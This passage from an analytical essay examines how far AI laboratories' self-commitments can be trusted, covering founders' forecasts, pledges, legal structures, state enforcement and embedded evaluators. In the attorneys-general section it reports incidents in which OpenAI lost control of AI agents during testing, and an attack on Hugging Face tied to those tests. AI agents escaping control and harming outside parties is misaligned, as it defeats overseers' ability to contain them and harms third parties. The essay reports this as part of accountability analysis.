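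The private emails support this. OpenAI announced ten times the sum its founders had planned to raise, and its 2019 post left out the licensing that the private draft had allowed for. OpenAI's forecasts about openness were similar in private and in public, but Sutskever mentioned recruitment only in private.

In each case, the public version omitted something that would have made OpenAI less attractive to readers. The founders also did not publicly share their uncertainty about OpenAI's structure. In their September 2017 letter, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they could not predict how choosing a structure would affect the organization, even a month ahead.

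Three comparisons from one laboratory are a small sample, and a gap does not always mean someone lied. Musk may have been sincere when he offered to cover any shortfall in the $1 billion. Writers also shorten drafts for innocent reasons. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* lists delusion, deception, honest mistakes and bad luck among the causes of failed forecasts. Sutskever's estimate of computing costs could easily have been an honest mistake, because the technology was changing so fast.

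Private messages can also be pitches. On the day Brockman sent his plan for 900 staff, Musk had threatened to reduce his involvement to "near zero" unless OpenAI changed course. An ambitious plan might have kept him interested. If some of the optimistic private forecasts were strategic too, the difference between public and private forecasts understates how much the founders exaggerated.

### Competition for capital

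DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic began with very different legal forms. By late 2026 all four sold AI products or belonged to a company that did. Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic were publicly traded or belonged to a publicly traded company, and OpenAI was preparing to go public. Companies that compete for capital would be expected to converge in this way.

Lévesque argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all started from the view that AI is too important to leave to purely corporate incentives, and all ended up following the market. The companies have become more alike in how they raise money than in who chooses their directors. It is too early to tell whether the remaining differences will change what they do when safety is expensive.

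The laboratories may also have converged by imitating each other, since they share founders and investors. People who have worked together are likely to copy each other's solutions even when they have other choices, so these four laboratories provide less evidence than four unrelated ones would.

Laboratories that did not need outside money, or whose investors did not require revenue, are a better test of whether financial pressure makes founders abandon their plans. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's early work, and DeepSeek has kept releasing its weights. SSI's investors have not required revenue, and it has also kept to its plan. Both cases fit the explanation, but xAI does not fit well. It gave up its status as a benefit corporation without any known demand from investors, and Musk was among the people least likely to run out of money.

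The need for capital was also partly a choice, because a laboratory that only studied other people's models would have needed far less. But once the founders decided to compete with Google, the pressure to raise it was predictable, and they were discussing it by 2017.

Google is a comparison case from before the AI laboratories. Its founders were still doctoral students at Stanford when they described their search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998). In an appendix on advertising, they wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" included a study of the dangers of phoning while driving, and they thought a search engine that sold phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its customers. They considered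 it crucial to have a competitive search engine that was "transparent and in the academic realm".

They founded Google as a company the same year and began selling search advertisements in 2000. In 2025 its parent, Alphabet, earned more than 70% of its revenue from online advertising (*Item 1A. Risk Factors* in its annual report). That is more than $280 billion of its $402.8 billion total revenue (*Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*).

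Brin and Page never promised that Google would not carry ads, and they may have thought they could avoid the bias they described. They understood the pressure on an advertising business very well, but they built one anyway. Their technical forecast was better. In another appendix, they were optimistic that a central search engine could keep up with the growth of the web. OpenAI's tax application was similarly right about language but wrong about products. People tend to retell the Google story because of how it turned out, so it illustrates the pressure but doesn't show how common such reversals are.

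### Selection

The same problem affects the AI laboratories. Suppose ten are founded. Three drop their original structure to raise money, and all three become famous. Seven keep it, and only one of those becomes famous. Anyone who studied only the four famous laboratories would find that 75% had dropped their original structure, compared with 30% of all ten, and would overestimate how often founders' plans fail.

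Some AI laboratories have kept their original structure. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the Allen Institute for AI as a nonprofit in 2014, and it was still one more than a decade later. It has published the weights, training data and code of its OLMo language models, which OpenAI has never done for its leading models. Few people outside the field have heard of OLMo, while more than a billion use ChatGPT every week.

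The Allen Institute, unlike OpenAI, also began with a founder who could fund it alone and did not expect it to outspend Google. Its survival as a nonprofit therefore supports the competition-for-capital explanation as well as the selection one, since a nonprofit can keep its form for a long time if its ambitions fit its budget.

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In 2022 they released a model with 20 billion, about 11% of the size they were aiming for. EleutherAI had kept its models open, so its founders were too optimistic about size but right about openness, nearly the reverse of OpenAI's founders. The organization still changed. It became a formal nonprofit with paid staff in 2023, and one of its founders, Connor Leahy, had by then started a company.

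These two cases show that organizational change was not inevitable, and they fit the prediction that unchanged laboratories would be smaller and less famous. They cannot show how common such laboratories are. Their founders' forecasts also cannot be scored as closely as those at OpenAI, because no lawsuit has exposed what these founders told each other in private.

SSI and DeepSeek fit the selection explanation poorly because both are well known and have so far kept to their founders' stated plans. If both are still following those plans in 2030, it will be harder to argue that a laboratory has to change to become important. If they change, they will look much more like OpenAI, which also kept its first plan for a few years.

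Selection also cannot explain why a given statement failed. OpenAI's $1 billion, for example, did not fall short because people chose to study OpenAI. But selection does affect how much people should infer from the failures when they hear a new founder's plans. Estimating the chance that a new laboratory will keep its plan would require a list of every laboratory founded in, say, 2015 to 2020, including those that closed or never became known, with each founder's statements recorded before anyone looked up the outcomes.

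## How far to trust an organization's commitments about itself

Nobody has compiled such a list, but recruits, donors, investors and governments still have to decide how much to rely on what a laboratory promises about itself. A skeptic could argue that they should hardly rely on it at all:

1. Founders have often misjudged what their organizations would do.
2. An organization keeps a promise about its own conduct only if it still wants to when the promise falls due.
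3. Having made the promise does little to change what it wants by then.

AI founders were good at forecasting that their laboratories would become more like ordinary businesses, but bad at forecasting how they would stay different. A promise to hold back or to accept outside control is a forecast of the second kind, so skepticism is justified for the promises that outsiders care about most, though most of the failures were OpenAI's.

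A laboratory can be right to drop a plan, as OpenAI arguably was when it stopped sharing its best models. But a laboratory can attribute almost any reversal to something it learned. That explanation is easier to believe if the laboratory said in advance what would change its mind, or if it gains nothing from the change. OpenAI gained little by releasing the full GPT-2 model in 2019 after first withholding it. Anthropic had more to gain when it relaxed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it.

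Organizations sometimes keep promises they would rather break. OpenAI's leaders wanted to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but gave up that plan in 2025 after two attorneys general intervened. It is harder to say whether a promise can change what an organization later wants, a question economists have studied since the 1970s.

### Why sincere promises fail

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government with good intentions and good information can still fail to carry out its best plan. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. If people believe it, they build elsewhere and the government saves the cost of the dams. But once people have built houses on the plain, the best policy is to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build there anyway. Economists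 call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best when the government announces it is no longer best when the government has to carry it out.

A laboratory's promise to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose the promise is worth 10 units to the laboratory because it attracts staff and reassures governments. The laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that it will have to pause, which would lose it 15 units. The expected loss is 7.5, so the promise is worth making. Years later its models become dangerous. The laboratory has already had the benefit of the promise, and it would now lose 15 by pausing but only, say, 5 in trust by continuing. It therefore does better by breaking the promise, even if it was sincere at the start and all its estimates were correct.

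Recruits who foresee this will not believe the promise, and then the laboratory loses the 10 as well. It would therefore gain from an arrangement that made it lose more than 15 if it broke its word.

Kydland and Prescott suggested one such arrangement for economic policy, in which Congress would set rules that took effect only after two years. A laboratory could similarly delay any loosening of its safety policy until six months after announcing it. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have relaxed a standard eight days before a release. The disadvantage is that the laboratory would have to follow some rules for six months after learning they were mistaken.

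The economist Thomas Schelling described more drastic commitment devices in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but has no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper blackmail material, such as proof of a shameful act. He also observed that a corporation benefits from being open to lawsuits, because otherwise nobody would lend it money or sign a contract with it.

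### Four questions about a pledge

Schelling's examples suggest asking who can waive a pledge, what the organization would lose by breaking it, who would notice, and who could sue. The answers differ greatly even among one laboratory's pledges.

| Pledge | Who can waive it? | Cost of breaking it | Who would notice? | Who could sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will stop competing with a careful rival that is ahead | OpenAI | Criticism | Few people, since OpenAI judges whether the condition holds | Nobody, as far as is known |
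| Anthropic will pause if safeguards are not ready (2023 to 2026) | Anthropic | Criticism, perhaps lost staff | Staff and evaluators | Nobody, as far as is known |
| The OpenAI Foundation will choose the company's directors | The Foundation's board, presumably after notifying California | A possible court case | The attorneys general | The attorneys general |
| The trust will choose most of Anthropic's directors | The trust together with large majorities of shareholders, and perhaps shareholders alone | A possible court case | Anyone, since directors' names are public | Some shareholders |
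| Microsoft will have access to OpenAI's models through 2032 | Microsoft | Damages | Microsoft | Microsoft |

OpenAI's promise to Microsoft is by far the most secure, because a rich company wants it kept and can go to court to enforce it. Anthropic's computing contracts are secure for the same reason. They also make it harder for Anthropic to slow down, since it has to keep paying its suppliers during a pause. The laboratories can make binding commitments, but they have made most of them to businesses.

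The public cannot sue a public benefit corporation's directors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that Anthropic's trust documents let shareholders enforce the trust if they have held a large enough stake for long enough.

A simple formula shows how much these protections could matter. A laboratory can keep a pledge in two ways: either keeping it never becomes costly, or it becomes costly and the laboratory keeps it anyway. So

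chance of keeping it = chance of no strain + (chance of strain × chance of holding under strain).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pledge never comes under strain. If a weak pledge has a 25% chance of holding under strain, the overall chance that it holds is 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.25) = 0.40, or 40%. If a legal duty or a vigilant outsider raises the chance of holding under strain to 75%, the overall chance is 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.75) = 0.80, or 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the same promise can deserve twice as much trust when someone else can enforce it.

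A good record can also mislead. Under the formula, if the chance of no strain is 80% instead of 20%, even the weak pledge has an 85% chance of surviving. A laboratory could keep nearly all its weak promises for years while money was plentiful, then break most of them when competition became fierce, even if its leaders were as honest as before. SSI, for example, has kept to its refusal to sell anything before superintelligence while investors have been willing to cover all its costs.

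### Pledges to governments

Pledges to governments make it possible to compare many companies at once. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, protect unreleased model weights, report their models' limitations and share information about risks.

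Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

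The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had the least time to comply. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Since both groups had more than 15 months to comply, Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were already closer to the commitments.

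Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right. None of the other five companies got full marks, so the average could be at most 20.8%.)

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so they can understate or overstate what companies did. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing, since describing its defenses could help thieves. Half the companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound even though they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that undermined it.

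The scores are even weaker evidence of whether a company would keep a pledge under pressure. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but those descriptions also serve as advertising. Only Anthropic described a program against insider threats, and less than five months after the study's cutoff it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It may well have kept the program, but nobody could have predicted the change from a score on one date. The scores also can't show that the pledges changed what companies did, because companies might have done much of this without promising to.

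Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in them which risks were intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the level they had defined as intolerable. By March 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published policies, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

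Publishing a document is the easy part of the pledge that companies made in Seoul. Anthropic published its policy early, but in 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause, which is hard to reconcile with that pledge. Each company also sets its own limits, so it can stay below a limit by raising it.

### Legal form and its limits

Founders often cite their company's legal form as the reason to trust them. Lévesque tested that idea in her November 2026 report and found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all chose money when it conflicted with their mission. If legal form constrained companies, the three should have behaved differently.

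*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announced the report, put the conclusion more carefully: corporate structure "alone" does not make companies live up to their missions. That version is easier to defend, because three companies that all give way to financial pressure may still give way by different amounts. Alphabet could end its talks with DeepMind's founders about independence, but OpenAI had to negotiate with two states because it had begun as a charity. After those negotiations, its nonprofit had the power to choose every director. Legal form made a difference there, mostly by giving outsiders a right to intervene.

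Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that directors who answer to nobody will do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors chose their own successors. Unilever controlled the finances and operations, while the board protected the social mission and brand. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, calls the agreement unique from the outset.

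For two decades Ben & Jerry's and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The Ben & Jerry's board says it even stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont in 2008. Then in July 2021, over Unilever's objection, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license of its Israeli producer, who also sold the ice cream in the West Bank. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the company soon lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it had also just reported disappointing results. A year later Unilever gave the producer permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

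Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where directors who did not trust Altman lost their seats while he kept his. They predict that few companies will choose to have such directors again unless investors can remove them. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

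Two failures are a small sample, and they also support a different conclusion, that the directors had too little power to win the fights they started. Ben & Jerry's directors controlled the brand's mission, but Unilever controlled the business and could transfer part of it to someone else. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep the staff. Making the directors easier to remove would have prevented the fights, but it would not have advanced their missions. The Ben & Jerry's directors still won some concessions in a later settlement, in which Unilever promised $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and regular purchases from Palestinian almond farmers. The two sides were soon in court over whether Unilever had kept those promises.

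Fried and Reiter make a better case for letting investors remove Anthropic's trustees. They argue that investors would hesitate to do so if humanity were really in danger, because the public would condemn them and governments might step in. This argument depends on whether the public can recognize the danger. Investors could plausibly say the trustees were overreacting if no one but the company and its trustees had seen the evidence.

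Lévesque thinks mission structures are too weak, and Fried and Reiter think they can be too strong. Both could be right, because guardians may give way for years and then overreach in a crisis. An outside body with its own legal powers could help with both problems, because it could act when directors did nothing and would have to justify its actions to a court.

### Attorneys general

State attorneys general have used such powers against OpenAI more than anyone else. California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had spent a year and a half investigating the restructuring and had secured concessions to ensure that safety "will be prioritized". These powers came from charity law, so he could not have demanded the same of Anthropic, xAI or SSI.

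Laws against deceptive business practices apply much more widely. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI said in August that it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring, and that the attack had not affected its customers' data.

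If Bonta wins, a state will be able to enforce a company's public statements about its own safety practices, even where no law required the company to make them. That would make clear who could sue over many voluntary pledges. It might also lead companies to promise less, since their lawyers would have good reason to replace "we will" with "we aim to", as Anthropic has already done in parts of its safety policy for other reasons.

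The lawsuit also shows how hard it is to notice a broken promise. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). By Bonta's account, OpenAI said it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face reported it, in which case even an honest company could not have told the public in time.

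The penalties may be too small to matter. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. OpenAI spends that much in a few minutes. A court could count many more violations, for example one for each customer OpenAI misled, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than these payments.

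Attorneys general also have limited staff and many other duties, and they can change their minds. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the states to modify the 2025 agreement should its structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price. Some states are adding capacity. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) reported in November that New York's attorney general had set up a unit to protect residents from AI risks to their safety and privacy.

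### Shareholders and securities law

Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken companies' incentives to put mission first. But she also sees new ways to hold listed companies to their word, through shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes.

Activists are unlikely to win votes at Anthropic, where the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Lawsuits are more promising. Under Delaware law, shareholders who want to sue a public benefit corporation's directors for ignoring its public purpose must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. In early December 2026, 2% of Anthropic was worth more than $40 billion, so the listing made such a lawsuit possible for a modest foundation or a group of wealthy donors. Winning would still be hard, because directors only have to balance the public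 purpose against other interests, and courts give them wide discretion in doing so.

Securities law requires a listed company to publish audited accounts and to disclose what investors would consider important. Shareholders can sue over false statements, but they usually have to show that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. Unilever's investors sued after the Ben & Jerry's dispute, arguing that the company had misled them about the risks. Their case failed because they could not show knowledge or recklessness, as Fried and Reiter note. A founder who was sincerely too optimistic would have the same defense.

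These rules also protect investors rather than the public. A company could comply by stating in its prospectus that it might abandon its safety commitments whenever competition required it. The disclosure would still be useful, and outsiders could compare it with what the company told recruits.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The most direct way to find out whether a laboratory is keeping its commitments is to have evaluators work inside it. Before 2026, evaluators inside laboratories mostly reviewed what the laboratory chose to show them. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it also saw five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*. But METR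 was checking an argument Anthropic had written, a narrower job than deciding independently what to investigate.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

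OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. More groups may notice more problems. But if they found something wrong with a model that was about to be released, a delay could prevent outsiders from learning about it in time to object.

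METR published its first assessment from inside Anthropic on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, a finding that a company's own reports might leave out. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. They at least know that the evidence exists and that METR has seen it, which they would not have known from a report by Anthropic alone.

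The comparison with bank examiners overstates how much oversight Anthropic is under. The law requires banks to admit examiners, and regulators can order a bank to change its practices. METR is inside Anthropic by invitation and cannot give it orders. It can make a broken promise more damaging to Anthropic by telling the public, but it also has to consider whether a harsh report would end its access. A law requiring independent audits would remove much of that pressure. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI asked California's governor for such a requirement after the Hugging Face attack.
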